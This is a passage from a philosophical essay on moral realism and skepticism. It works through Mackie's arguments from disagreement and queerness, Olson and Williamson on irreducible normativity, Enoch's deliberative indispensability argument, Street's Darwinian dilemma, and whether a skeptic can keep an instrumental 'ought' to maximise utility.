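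A skeptic who redefines "ought" has a related problem. Harman imagines someone who finds our moral words confused and redefines "ought" to mean whatever satisfies the most interests. He is free to do so, but he may cheat by returning to the ordinary sense when it suits him. Likewise, a skeptic who redefines "you ought to" as "this serves your utility function" can no longer use the word to tell people that they would be mistaken to live by anything else.

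### Disagreement and queerness

J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values, and his reasons went beyond their failure to explain things. Harvard University (2018) counts at least four arguments in the first chapter of his *Ethics* (1977). The most famous are the argument from disagreement, which he called the argument from relativity, and the argument from queerness. Most scholars call him an error theorist, but *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind and that he thought values exist but are subjective. If so, his view was closer to Sam's than to the views of the people who usually cite him.

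MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarises the argument from disagreement in two steps: people disagree a great deal about morality, and the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts for them to agree about. Mackie did not think that disagreement alone disproves objectivity, since scientists disagree about matters of fact too. He thought that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. In an example that Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* discusses, people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they already live that way, not because they discovered that it was good and organised their marriages accordingly.

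Realists can reply that people who share basic principles will still reach different verdicts if their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. Two societies may both think children should be safe but disagree about arranged marriage because they disagree about what makes a marriage safe. Mackie accepted that this explains some of the variation. But he thought people often judge particular acts immediately, without reasoning from a principle, and he expected such reactions to follow local custom.

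Some skeptics say that a dispute has no right answer if it would survive agreement on every other fact and nobody could say, even in principle, how to settle it. They compare it to a quarrel over whether chocolate or vanilla is the better flavour. But the dispute about moral realism is itself of this kind, so the rule implies that it has no right answer either, and the skeptic thinks his own answer is right. Disagreement better supports caution than the conclusion that there is no right answer. If equally informed people have opposite moral reactions, at least some of those reactions are unreliable, even if there is a fact about who is right.

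Mackie's other main argument is that objective values would be very odd. They would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and we would apparently need a special faculty to detect them. *The Argument from Queerness* treats this as several arguments, each about a feature of objective values that has no place in a scientific view of the world. One feature is objective prescriptivity. If kindness were objectively good, its goodness would somehow direct people to be kind, whatever they wanted.

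The oddness of objective values is only weak evidence against them, since magnetic fields and consciousness are strange too, and few people would stop believing in either for that reason. Mackie's better point is that objective values would be odd in a way that nothing else helps us understand. He knew that philosophers would cite numbers and necessary truths as equally strange. He replied that we should look for accounts of these that fit with what we learn from experience, and that anything we could not explain this way would be open to the same suspicion as values.

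An error theorist must show both that moral claims imply the odd feature and that nothing has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, some opponents reply that a morality without this feature would still be a morality, and others that there is nothing wrong with the feature. The entry reports that David Lewis thought the first dispute might have no answer. He held that nothing strictly deserves the name "value", because it would have to meet an impossible condition, but that some of our dispositions to value things come close enough if we speak loosely. He thought it was mainly a matter of temperament whether someone who learns this should call himself a skeptic.

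### Olson's argument and Williamson's reply

Jonas Olson revived the argument from queerness in *Moral Error Theory* (2014). According to Williamson's *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), Olson rejects versions of it that concern how moral facts depend on other facts, how we know them, or how they motivate us. He keeps only the claim that moral facts involve a strange relation of *favouring*. If Sam morally ought to clear the steps for an old woman, some fact, such as her frailty, counts in favour of his doing so.

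Olson has no objection to facts that count in favour of acts only relative to certain ends. The rules of etiquette favour writing a thank-you letter in this way, and the rules of grammar favour "we were" over "we was". But the old woman's frailty is supposed to favour Sam's shovelling whatever his ends are. Olson calls this kind of favouring *irreducibly normative*. He argues that it is queer and that moral facts entail it, so moral facts are queer too. If there are no queer facts, then there are no moral facts. His argument is narrower than Mackie's and targets irreducible normativity, which is exactly what Sam denies.

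Williamson's reply uses a standard theory in logic and semantics, on which two expressions pick out the same property if they necessarily apply to the same things. On this theory, being three-sided and being three-angled are the same property, although one term describes a triangle's sides and the other its angles. Suppose, as many realists think, that torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong. Then "tortures for fun" and "wrongly tortures for fun" necessarily apply to the same cases, so they pick out the same relation between torturer and victim. Since we can express that relation without normative words, it is not irreducibly normative in the sense of being expressible only in normative terms. A realist who accepts this argument can reject Olson's first premise.

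Olson may mean only that the favouring is not relative to anybody's ends, but Williamson asks what would be mysterious about that. He argues that if the relation itself is mysterious, it should be mysterious under any description, yet nobody finds "tortures for fun" metaphysically puzzling. He concludes that the puzzle comes from our words. He also objects that Olson claims to have found a problem at the deepest level of metaphysics without explaining what relations are.

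Williamson's other objection is about negation. If there are no moral facts, as Olson holds, then it is not a fact that torturing for fun is always impermissible. But if it is not always impermissible, then it is sometimes permissible, which looks like another moral fact. Comparing moral words with "haunted" doesn't avoid the problem, because if there are no ghosts, "not haunted" is true of every house. Williamson says Olson can avoid it only by treating moral words as gibberish, which is a serious drawback.

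Error theorists have a better reply. In a land without laws, no law forbids or permits parking on the grass. An error theorist could similarly say that torture is "not impermissible" only in the sense that no moral standard forbids it. Williamson points out that Olson counts permissibility as irreducibly normative, which seems to allow this distinction if "permissible" means more than "not forbidden". But Olson would then have to explain why moral words don't follow the usual logic, on which whatever is not impermissible is permissible.

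Williamson's reply about properties also has a drawback. On his theory, if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, then the fact that it is wrong is the same as the fact that seven is prime, since both hold in every possible world. Many philosophers take this as a reason to distinguish facts more finely. Williamson answers that their theories are less developed, and that Olson has to refute realists on the realists' own assumptions. He seems right that a realist can consistently resist Olson. But he supposes that torture is necessarily wrong only for illustration, and gives no evidence for it. The skeptic can also ask what makes the word "wrong" apply to torture for everybody, and why the property it refers to should matter to a person who enjoys torturing.

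### What we need in order to decide

David Enoch accepts that moral facts may not explain what we observe, but argues against the first premise. In *Taking morality seriously*, Enoch (2013) defends irreducibly normative truths, for example that people ought to take an interest in how their own lives will go and ought not to humiliate one another. One of his main arguments is that we cannot deliberate without such truths. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, he compares this argument to the one that we should believe in numbers because we cannot do science without them.

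Suppose Sam can't decide whether to look after his father or take a job abroad. He is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, not predicting what he will do or picking arbitrarily, as he might between two identical tins of soup. He would not bother if he thought there was no answer to find. According to Enoch, deliberation therefore commits him to normative truths.

Enoch then argues that we are entitled to believe in whatever best explains our observations because we cannot reasonably give up trying to explain the world, and explanation requires such beliefs. He argues that we cannot reasonably give up deliberating either, and that deliberation requires belief in normative truths. He concludes that if we are justified in believing in electrons because explanation requires it, we are also justified in believing in normative truths.

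An obvious objection is that a belief we need in order to deliberate might be false. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming that their choice is free from all prior causes, but that would not show that it is. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, contends that the two kinds of indispensability differ in an important way, which allows us to accept Enoch's argument about explanation and reject his argument about deliberation. One difference seems clear. Electrons must exist if they explain the reading on a meter, whereas deliberation seems to require only that the person deliberating believe there is an answer. *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* likewise describes Enoch's claim as one about which belief is indispensable to choosing what to do.

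Enoch can reply that the objection also threatens science. A skeptic about explanation could ask why our best explanations of the world should be true, and we have no proof that they are. But the success of physics gives us some reassurance. If there were no electrons or anything like them, it would be remarkable that engineers who assume electrons exist can build working radios. A person who assumes there are objective norms when making decisions gets no comparable sign that the assumption is right.

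It is also doubtful whether deliberation needs truths as strong as Enoch's. Sam could be trying to discover what he cares about most, or what he would care about after thinking it over. His question would then have an answer, but one that depended entirely on him. Enoch has to show that Sam must be looking for something more. Enoch has a point that people seldom experience a hard decision as research into their own psychology. Sam thinks about his father's needs and hardly at all about his own desires. But he could still be trying to find out what he cares about, just as a man absorbed in a novel may be reading for enjoyment without thinking about his enjoyment.

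### Norms of evidence

The skeptic's first premise is about what we have *reason* to believe, so it is a normative claim. Realists argue that we must either accept both moral norms and norms of evidence or reject both. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends moral norms by pointing out that norms of evidence, which we already trust, are open to the same objections.

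We can see the problem by applying Harman's test to the physicist again. Besides thinking that a proton has gone by, he thinks that the trail is *good evidence* for one. We can explain why he thinks so by citing his training, without assuming that the trail really is good evidence. If we should reject norms that we don't need to explain anything, it seems we should reject the norm that the trail supports belief in a proton, and with it the skeptic's demand that Ruth provide evidence.

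The usual reply is that norms of evidence are hypothetical. Believing involves aiming at truth, so anyone who forms beliefs already has the aim that makes evidence matter. A person who says "it is raining, but I have no interest in whether that's true" does not understand what belief is. On this view, the skeptic tells Ruth only that she should follow the evidence *if* she wants accurate beliefs, which she does. Morality has no such built-in aim, and people can act while pursuing very different things.

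Realists answer with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Suppose Anna expects emeralds dug up in 2031 to be green, while Boris expects them to be grue, and therefore blue. They have seen the same emeralds, and both want true beliefs. Nearly everyone thinks Boris is being unreasonable, but that aim does not explain why, because he shares it.

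Past success does not distinguish the two rules either, since both have predicted every emerald so far equally well. If the emeralds of 2031 turned out to be blue, we would still say that Anna's expectation had been the reasonable one. Being reasonable is therefore different from being right. Realists conclude that some ways of learning from evidence are better than others, whatever the learner wants.

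The skeptic can say that Anna is reasonable by the standards of induction that nearly all of us share, and that Boris is reasonable by his own. The shared standards run so deep that they feel categorical. But once Anna and Boris have made their standards explicit, it is hard to see what they disagree about, since each can agree about what follows from the other's standards. The realist thinks there is a further question of whose standards are better, and the skeptic asks, "Better by what standard?" Sam gives Ruth the same reply, and anyone who gives it here must be prepared to say that Boris is making no mistake.

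Some skeptics reply that norms of evidence are self-justifying because nobody can argue without using them, whereas we can easily imagine people who live by a different morality. But if being indispensable to argument is enough to show that norms of evidence are objectively valid, it becomes harder to dismiss Enoch's claim that norms of action are valid because we can't deliberate without them.

The skeptic has two consistent options. He could accept objective norms of evidence and reject objective moral norms, but then he needs an objection to morality other than that its norms would hold whatever we want. Or he could say that all norms, including norms of evidence, depend on people's aims. He could then still argue with Ruth, because she shares his interest in truth and most of his standards, but he could not say that she would be objectively wrong to adopt different standards. Whether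 he can consistently deny all reasons is a separate question, which comes up again with the ought of maximising utility.

The fact that some norms of evidence are objective does not imply that any moral norms are. Someone could think that Boris really ought to expect green emeralds but that nobody really ought to be kind. So the realist also needs evidence for moral norms in particular.

### Moral intuitions

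The evidence realists most often give is that some moral claims seem true. Torturing a baby for fun seems wrong, and it seems that it would still be wrong if everyone approved. Realists say we are entitled to trust such appearances until we have a reason not to, just as a person who sees a table is entitled to believe that it is there. Intuitions can still be wrong. A person whose hand passes through the table should stop trusting their eyes, but the mere possibility of a hallucination does not oblige them to doubt what they see.

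Defenders of intuition argue that everyone relies on it somewhere. We do not derive the law of non-contradiction from anything more basic, because we would need the law for the derivation. Even critics of intuition rely on it. For example, psychologists have found that people often think two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. We know this is a mistake because we can see, when we think carefully, that it could not be right.

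Skeptics reply that we can test other intuitions against the world. You can check your eyesight by touching the table, and you can check that eight minus three is five by taking three apples out of a bag of eight. You can't check in this way whether torture is wrong. The contrast is real, but it is weaker for principles of logic, since we would have to use them to interpret any test. We can test moral views against one another. The principle that we should always save the greater number seems plausible until we apply it to the man in Room 306. But this only compares some of our moral reactions with others, and a community could make its prejudices perfectly consistent in the same way.

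Subjectivists and expressivists can agree that it is wrong to torture babies, so the evidence for realism has to be the further impression that it would be wrong whatever anybody wanted or felt. Many people have this impression, but some say they don't, and find it just as obvious that goals cannot be correct or incorrect. The realist can still trust his own impression, but he has to explain why theirs should count for less.

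Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that we cannot use moral intuitions to refute someone who thinks that nothing is right or wrong. Moral nihilists already expect us to find torture wrong, and they think we are mistaken. Anyone who answers that torture is obviously wrong assumes what nihilists deny. In *Moral skepticisms* (2006), he concludes that none of the main ways of defending moral beliefs rules out nihilism.

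He does not think this makes all moral beliefs equally bad. He holds that we are justified in believing something only relative to a set of alternatives, which he calls a contrast class. Ruth may be justified in thinking that Sam should clear the steps rather than leave them icy or charge the old woman for the work. She has considered these possibilities and has grounds for preferring the first. But if we add the possibility that nobody morally ought to do anything, those grounds no longer help her, because they are all moral.

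Some realists answer that nihilists beg the question just as much when they deny that torture is wrong. This is fair if the nihilist offers only his denial. We can also have good grounds for a belief without being able to persuade an opponent who rejects them. Pointing to a table won't persuade a man who thinks life is a dream, since he will say that we dreamed it, but few of us conclude that we have no reason to believe in tables. If Sinnott-Armstrong's argument shows that Ruth's moral beliefs lack support, a similar argument seems to show that our beliefs about tables lack support too.

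The nihilist has a stronger case than someone who suggests we are dreaming. Nobody has independent evidence that we are dreaming, but everyone agrees that upbringing helps shape our moral reactions, and evolution has probably shaped them too. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, even when the room is at 20 degrees. Moral intuitions would likewise be no evidence of moral facts if we would have had the same intuitions whatever those facts were.

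## Whether evolution explains moral belief without moral truth

The best-known argument that our moral intuitions do not depend on moral truth appeals to natural selection. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that selection has shaped what human beings value, and that realists cannot explain how humans with this evolutionary history came to know objective truths about value.

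Her argument targets any claim, moral or not, that someone has a reason to do something, if the claim is supposed to hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She uses "evaluative attitudes" to mean desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgments about what is good, and the unreflective sense that a situation calls for a certain response. If her argument works, it counts against objective reasons to be prudent as much as against objective reasons to be moral.

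### How selection shaped what people value

People in very different societies tend to think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay a kindness. We can imagine creatures who put strangers' children first and think that a kindness deserves an injury in return. Street thinks evolution helps explain why we are not like them. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who attacked them, and biologists have theories of how helping relatives and returning favours could have spread. Chimpanzees also protect their young and tend to help those who have groomed or fed them, which suggests that such tendencies are older than human culture.

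On Street's account, selection worked on simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and not directly on beliefs about justice. Our ancestors had these tendencies long before they could put a judgment into words or question it. Culture and reflection have since led people to many different values, so if one person thinks we should return favours and another does not, the difference probably comes from culture or upbringing, not genes. Her argument requires only that if the basic tendencies had been very different, our considered values would have been very different too.

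If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and the mothers would not hold it against them and would soon mate with them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might be overwhelmingly devoted to the community and think our own survival good only when it helped the others. A moralist in that species might tell Sam to leave the old woman to freeze because she no longer does any work for the village.

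Street admits that the details are speculative and that not every trait spread because it was useful. But her general claim is modest, and most of her critics accept it.

### The dilemma

Realists have to say how the pressures that shaped our values relate to the objective truths about value. If they say there is no relation, Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Out of countless possible sets of values, selection pushed our ancestors towards those that helped them reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these were also the true ones, so most of our value judgments would probably be wrong.

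Realists may say that we can use reason to correct our values. Street replies that when we reflect on our values, we can only test some of them against others. For example, a man may give up his contempt for foreigners because he thinks that suffering matters whoever feels it. If selection has distorted all our values, he is correcting one unreliable judgment with another.

Realists might therefore prefer to say that selection led us towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On this *tracking* account, people think they have special duties to their children because they do have them, and ancestors who could recognise such truths reproduced more successfully.

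Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. Ancestors who felt they should care for their children did so, and so more of their children survived. On her account, a value judgment works a little like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove, because it links a situation to a useful response whether or not the judgment is true.

Her hypothesis is simpler, because it needs only the feelings and their effects, not objective values as well. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may burn or be eaten, but it is unclear how noticing a moral truth would help an animal survive. Many truths are useless to an animal, such as truths about radio waves of very low frequency, and a sense organ for detecting them would waste energy. Finally, her hypothesis explains more. People readily favour their own group over outsiders, though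 many of us now think this is unjustified. Such favouritism could have spread because insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return help. Someone who thinks that selection made us see the truth has to explain it another way.

Some philosophers think tracking is a better hypothesis than this. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Naturalist realists seem best placed to defend it. If being wrong were, say, the same thing as harming the people one lives with, our ancestors could have benefited from noticing which acts were wrong. But Street asks how naturalists know that wrongness is that natural fact rather than another. They have to consult their moral judgments, which selection has influenced, and it is even harder to see how knowing what wrongness consists of could have helped anyone have children.

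Street's hypothesis also has gaps. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) asks why we evolved moral judgments instead of just the motives, if the judgments were useful only because they motivated people. Some judgments, such as that an act is permitted but not required, hardly seem to motivate anyone. Berker expects that a fuller evolutionary account could address these problems, and he does not deny that selection shaped our values. The gaps would support moral realism only if explaining them required moral truths.

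### Two conclusions

Even if the dilemma works, we could conclude either that we do not know what the objective values are, if there are any, or that value depends on our attitudes.

Street concludes that no normative truths hold independently of our attitudes. To reach this conclusion, she needs the further premise that many of our value judgments are true and that we know they are. Most people would grant this. We ordinarily think we know that it is bad to break a leg, and if we do know this but could not know it if realism were true, then realism is false. But Berker points out that Street dismisses the skeptical alternative as implausible without arguing against it. He concludes that her argument supports, at most, the claim that either no normative truths hold independently of our attitudes or we do not know what the normative truths are. Even if we rule out ignorance, error theorists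 can agree that no normative truths hold independently of our attitudes, because they think there are no normative truths at all.

Realists, error theorists and Street can all accept the same evolutionary history, so the biology does not show which of them is right. A biologist may be able to explain why people came to value their children, but whether children are valuable because people value them is a different question.

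The conclusion Sam can draw depends on what he claims to know. If he doubts all value judgments, he cannot use any of them to refute realism, and he can conclude only that nobody knows what is objectively valuable. If he is certain that he has reason to get his car out of the ditch, he can argue as Street does. But then he thinks there are real reasons, and he disagrees with Ruth only about where they come from.

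Berker also argues that Street's own theory faces a version of the problem she raises. Street thinks, roughly, that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's values. This explains how Sam can be mostly right about his own reasons, however he came by his values, since those values help determine his reasons. But it does not explain how Ruth can be right about Sam's reasons, which depend on his mind and not on hers. Ruth can find out what he values by talking to him, but to infer his reasons from his values she has to know that reasons depend on values, which is another philosophical truth that selection did not equip anyone to detect.

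Street answers that her theory does not rest on what natural selection made us care about, because an alien with entirely different values could reach it from the same arguments. This answer is good but incomplete, because the alien would have to share our standards for judging arguments, and Street believes her dilemma can be extended to realism about those standards.

### Third factors

Street assumes that if selection led us towards the truth, it did so because recognising the truth was useful. Berker replies that this does not follow. Suppose Sam tells Ruth on Monday that he will stay at home on Tuesday, and he does. Sam's intention explains both Ruth's true belief and his staying at home, although neither caused the other.

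Robert Nozick suggested a similar explanation for ethics, and Enoch and several other realists have developed it. In a simple version, survival is good, and selection favoured creatures that valued survival because they were more likely to survive. Our belief that survival is good is therefore true, and not by coincidence, even though the goodness of survival never caused anything. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because a third fact explains both why a judgment was useful and why it is true. For example, children will starve without food, which explains why parents who felt bound to feed their children left more descendants. According to realists, the same fact also helps to explain why parents ought to feed them.

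Street objects that this reply takes as a premise that survival is good, when she had asked how realists could know that. The moralist from the insect-like species could argue in the same way that dying for the colony is good, that selection favoured those who thought so, and that his species was therefore lucky enough to evolve true beliefs.

Realists answer that we also cannot show that our senses are reliable without using them. Parfit compares Street to a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could provide this proof, but the clock might still be right.

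Street accepts that a defence of the senses is ultimately circular but thinks it is still informative. Berker quotes her explanation that we can run into the objects around us, eat them or be eaten by them, so creatures that could detect them did better. The explanation shows why accuracy was useful, rather than just repeating that the objects we see are there. By contrast, creatures with very different values could each give a third-factor explanation of why their own values were right.

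This seems to be the best reply to third-factor explanations, though it does not refute them. These explanations show how we could know about objective values without a miracle, if there are values of roughly the kind we believe in. But they give someone who doubts that there are objective values no reason to believe in them. They also give realists no independent way to tell good influences on our moral beliefs from bad ones. Selection seems to have favoured loyalty to one's own group as well as care for one's children, and realists who think it misled us about outsiders must rely on their own moral judgment to say so.

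Berker thinks the remaining difficulty is how to justify trusting our most basic faculties without begging the question, a problem much older than Darwin. He argues that evolution adds little to this problem and that giving up realism does not solve it.

### Reflection and mathematics

Realists can also argue that moral knowledge need not come directly from selection. Selection gave us a general ability to reason, which was useful for finding food and dealing with neighbours, and we now apply it to questions that our ancestors never considered. For example, we can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although our ancestors did not need such proofs to survive. Perhaps people used the same ability to discover that slavery is wrong.

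Street considers this reply, using astrophysics as the example. She thinks an ability to grasp objective values would have to be highly specialised, like the eye, and would be very unlikely to arise as an accidental by-product of something else. Astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities to understand the physical world. If moral knowledge likewise grew out of a simpler ability to grasp values, realists have to explain where that ability came from, and they face the same dilemma again. Realists can answer that moral knowledge needs no special ability, because people can find mistakes in ethics with the same reasoning they use to find mistakes in geometry.

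It is harder to explain where moral reasoning gets its premises. A woman who saw three wolves enter a thicket and two come out did better if she expected a third, so experience could correct some simple beliefs about number. Mathematical knowledge may still need more explanation than it seems to, because a critic may say that the wolf mattered to her and not any truth about numbers. But it is hard to imagine a different arithmetic that would have served her as well, and easy to imagine the insect-like species. Its members might reason as carefully as we do, and careful reasoning could make each species' values more consistent without bringing the two sets of values closer together.

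### The moral lottery

Street has also compared the realist to a woman who insists that she has won the New York lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. The realist likewise believes that, out of many coherent sets of values, hers is one of the few correct ones. Chappell (2011) rejects the comparison in *Knowing What Matters (draft)*. We give each lottery ticket the same tiny chance because we know how the draw works. But no draw decided whether pain is good or bad, so we do not have to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, and it seems far more likely that pain is bad.

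A reader who commented on the draft replied that chance is irrelevant. If the organisers took the winning number from a distant stretch of the digits of pi, chance would play no part, but the woman would be just as unreasonable to be confident that she had won. Chappell could answer that nothing favours the woman's number over the others, whereas pain seems evidently bad. But if selection would have made pain seem bad whether or not it was, we still have to ask whether that impression is any evidence that pain is bad.

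Chappell argues that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge, whatever the evolutionary origin of that psychology and even if they cannot prove it reliable. He distinguishes a person whose way of thinking happens to hit on the truth from a person who was lucky to acquire a good way of thinking. A girl who narrowly escaped being raised in a cult was lucky, but her luck gives her no reason to doubt what she learned at school.

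This position is coherent, and if it is right, Ruth may know that Sam ought to help. But the insect-like moralist can say the same about himself with equal confidence, and neither can tell from the inside which one was lucky. The girl is better off because she can check much of what she learned at school against things that neither her teachers nor the cult control.

### Williamson's reply

Williamson argues that Street's dilemma does not rule out realism as she defined it, the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. He sets aside the question of how we know about values.

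Suppose our attitudes determine what the word "good" refers to. Our word might refer to whatever relieves suffering, while the insect-like species uses it to refer to whatever serves the colony. Street says that this is not genuine realism, because neither group would be mistaken and they would merely be talking past each other. Williamson compares "good" with "water". People on another planet might use "water" for a liquid that looks like ours but has a different chemical structure, and they would not contradict us by saying "Water is not H2O". Our surroundings helped to determine what our word refers to, but water is H2O regardless of our surroundings. Likewise, our attitudes may determine what "good" refers to, but whether something relieves suffering need not depend on our attitudes towards it.

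Williamson thinks many ordinary evaluations are local in this way. When a leopard chases an impala, catching it would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala, and neither animal is mistaken. What nourishes or poisons them does not depend on their attitudes. People may then reach less local judgments by removing their bias towards themselves, their families or their species, much as physicists have removed local assumptions from their picture of the world. He sees nothing in general evolutionary considerations that limits how far this process could go.

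He seems right that Street's definition allows more than she intended. But Sam could accept this kind of realism and still stay indoors, just as he could if he accepted naturalism. The comparison with physics also needs a way to distinguish removing a bias from losing sight of something important. Physicists who gave up the assumption that the earth stands still could explain more of what they observed. A father who gives up his partiality towards his children has no such evidence that his view has improved, and many people would say he has made it worse.

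### Pain and the reach of the argument

The badness of one's own pain is a hard case for Street because it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's opinion. She argues that realists face a problem whether or not they define pain as a sensation that the sufferer unreflectively dislikes.

If realists leave dislike out of the definition of pain, a drug could make a man with a broken leg enjoy his pain. He would still have reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself gave him a reason to stop it. Street adds that natural selection explains why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations, since creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants. If realists include dislike in the definition, the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude. Some patients report that after taking drugs or having surgery they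 feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it.

Realists can accept that pain is bad only if it is unpleasant. They can say that a man in agony has reason to relieve it even if he has convinced himself that it does not matter. His agony involves dislike, but the general truth that suffering gives people a reason to stop it would not depend on what anyone thought or wanted. Street's definition of realism obscures this possibility by counting the dislike as an evaluative attitude. She can still ask how realists know the general truth, since natural selection would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true.

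Pressed this far, the argument also threatens standards that Street uses. It does not undermine ordinary beliefs about the world, because we can best explain why believing in fires was useful by referring to actual fires. But Street rejects the tracking account partly because her own hypothesis is simpler, and she thinks realism about reasons for belief faces the same dilemma. If it does, she is in the same position as the skeptic who asks Ruth for evidence, and can appeal to simplicity only as a standard her readers share.

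The evolutionary argument applies equally to instrumental reasons. Creatures that wanted food but saw no reason to go and get it would have starved, so natural selection explains why nearly all of us think we have reason to take the means to our ends. This explanation does not require that anyone objectively ought to do so. Street can accept this, because she argues against realism about all reasons for action. But if Sam uses her argument to dismiss Ruth's objective "ought", he cannot keep an objective "ought" to maximise his own utility function.

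## Whether the skeptic can keep the ought of maximising utility

People who agree with Sam often conclude that, if there is nothing we objectively ought to do, we should stop feeling guilty and just do what we want. *Realism and Rationality*, which draws on Parfit's work, objects that this inference is invalid. "You should do what you want" is itself a claim about what you should do, so if no such claims are true, this one isn't either. We could equally well infer that we should maximise everyone's happiness, do the opposite of what we want, or do anything else.

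Rejecting moral demands doesn't establish that we ought to maximise our utility functions, though doing what we want seems to be what is left once nobody can demand anything of us. When a teacher leaves the room, we can predict that most of the children will do as they like, but not that they ought to. Suppose one girl would love to draw on the blackboard but stays in her seat out of habit. If "you ought to serve your utility function" is advice, the skeptic has to say that she is making a mistake, and the teacher's absence doesn't show that she is.

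The skeptic might answer that he is expressing support for a way of life, not stating a truth. According to *Realism and Rationality*, this is doubtful, since such people usually talk as if maximising the satisfaction of their desires were the *correct* policy. Even if he is only expressing support, Ruth can equally well express support for kindness.

The advice is also less definite than it sounds. Suppose Sam can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected him to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected him to take both. According to evidential decision theory, he should choose the act with the highest expected payoff given that he chooses it, so he should take only the closed box. According to causal decision theory, he should choose the act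 that he expects to bring about the most. His choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so he should take both. Sam just wants more money, so his utility function is the same under either theory. Someone who tells him to maximise it still has to tell him which theory to follow, and if there are no normative facts, neither is correct.

The skeptic can respond by turning his "ought" into a description, by making an exception for the rule that we should take the means to our ends, or by giving up "ought" altogether.

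### Oughts that only describe

According to end-relational theories, to say that someone ought to do something means roughly that doing it would promote some end, whether or not the speaker mentions that end. "Children ought to eat vegetables" means that vegetables would be good for their health. "You ought to move your bishop" means that moving it would help you win. These are ordinary facts, and Sam can accept them without believing in anything strange.

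But the theory allows far too many oughts for the skeptic's purposes. Sam ought to clear the steps in order to free his car, and he also ought to clear them in order to save the old woman from a broken hip, even if he hates her. So the theory gives the skeptic no ground for saying that "you ought to" means *at most* "this serves your utility function". If we fill in the end in his own principle, we get "in order to serve your utility function, you ought to serve your utility function", which is true in the same way as "in order to be kind, you ought to be kind".

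It is also unclear whether the skeptic can use this "ought" to give advice. A detective investigating a failed murder may say that the killer ought to have used arsenic without recommending it. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, raises this difficulty for a related view, on which "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means only that you would be motivated to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it. She objects that this is a prediction about you, not a recommendation.

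A defender of descriptive oughts can reply that people mostly need information. If your tooth hurts and you learn that a dentist can save it, you will probably call one without being told to. A map can likewise help a traveller, although it contains no recommendation to travel.

This reply fails when the hearer already has the information. A smoker may know what cigarettes do to her, prefer on the whole to stop, and still light another. If "ought" only describes, her doctor can repeat the facts but cannot add that she is going wrong by ignoring them. The skeptic also cannot tell a man who sacrifices what he most wants out of duty that he is making a mistake. The skeptic can say that the man isn't maximising his own utility, but the man may agree and still see no reason to change.

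### Whether means and ends are special

Skeptics who still want to give real advice usually make an exception for instrumental reason. They deny that anyone ought to have any particular ends but hold that we ought to take the means to whatever ends we have. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that philosophers once commonly thought practical rationality required nothing else, though more of them now accept other requirements.

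James Dreier defended the exception in *Humean Doubts*. Suppose Ann wants to catch the nine o'clock train and believes that she must leave now to catch it, but this doesn't incline her to leave. Giving her a desire to take the means to her ends wouldn't help. She would then have a further end, and leaving the house would be a means to it, but Ann's trouble is that wanting an end doesn't move her to take the means. A third desire would fail for the same reason.

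Dreier took the idea from a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. In a simpler version of Carroll's geometrical example, the tortoise agrees that if it is raining the street is wet, and that it is raining, but he won't accept that the street is wet. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the street is wet. The tortoise still won't accept that the street is wet. A rule of inference cannot be just one more premise, because we need a rule to get from premises to a conclusion. Similarly, the means-end rule cannot be just one more desire.

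This does distinguish the means-end rule from Ruth's demand. When Ruth says that Sam ought to be kind, he can ask which of his desires kindness would serve. If he asks the same about taking the means to his ends, he is already relying on the rule he is questioning, since without it none of his desires would give him a reason to act.

But this makes the means-end rule indispensable, which may not be enough to give it authority. It also leaves the skeptic with a rule that applies to everyone, whatever they want. *Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2023) sets out how Jean Hampton and Korsgaard use this against the skeptic. Even if nearly everyone wants to take the means to their ends, the rule is supposed to apply equally to someone who doesn't. Hampton argues that a naturalist who finds the authority of moral oughts too mysterious to believe in should say the same of this rule's authority. A skeptic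 who accepts the rule can no longer reject Ruth's "ought" just because it is supposed to bind him whatever his aims are.

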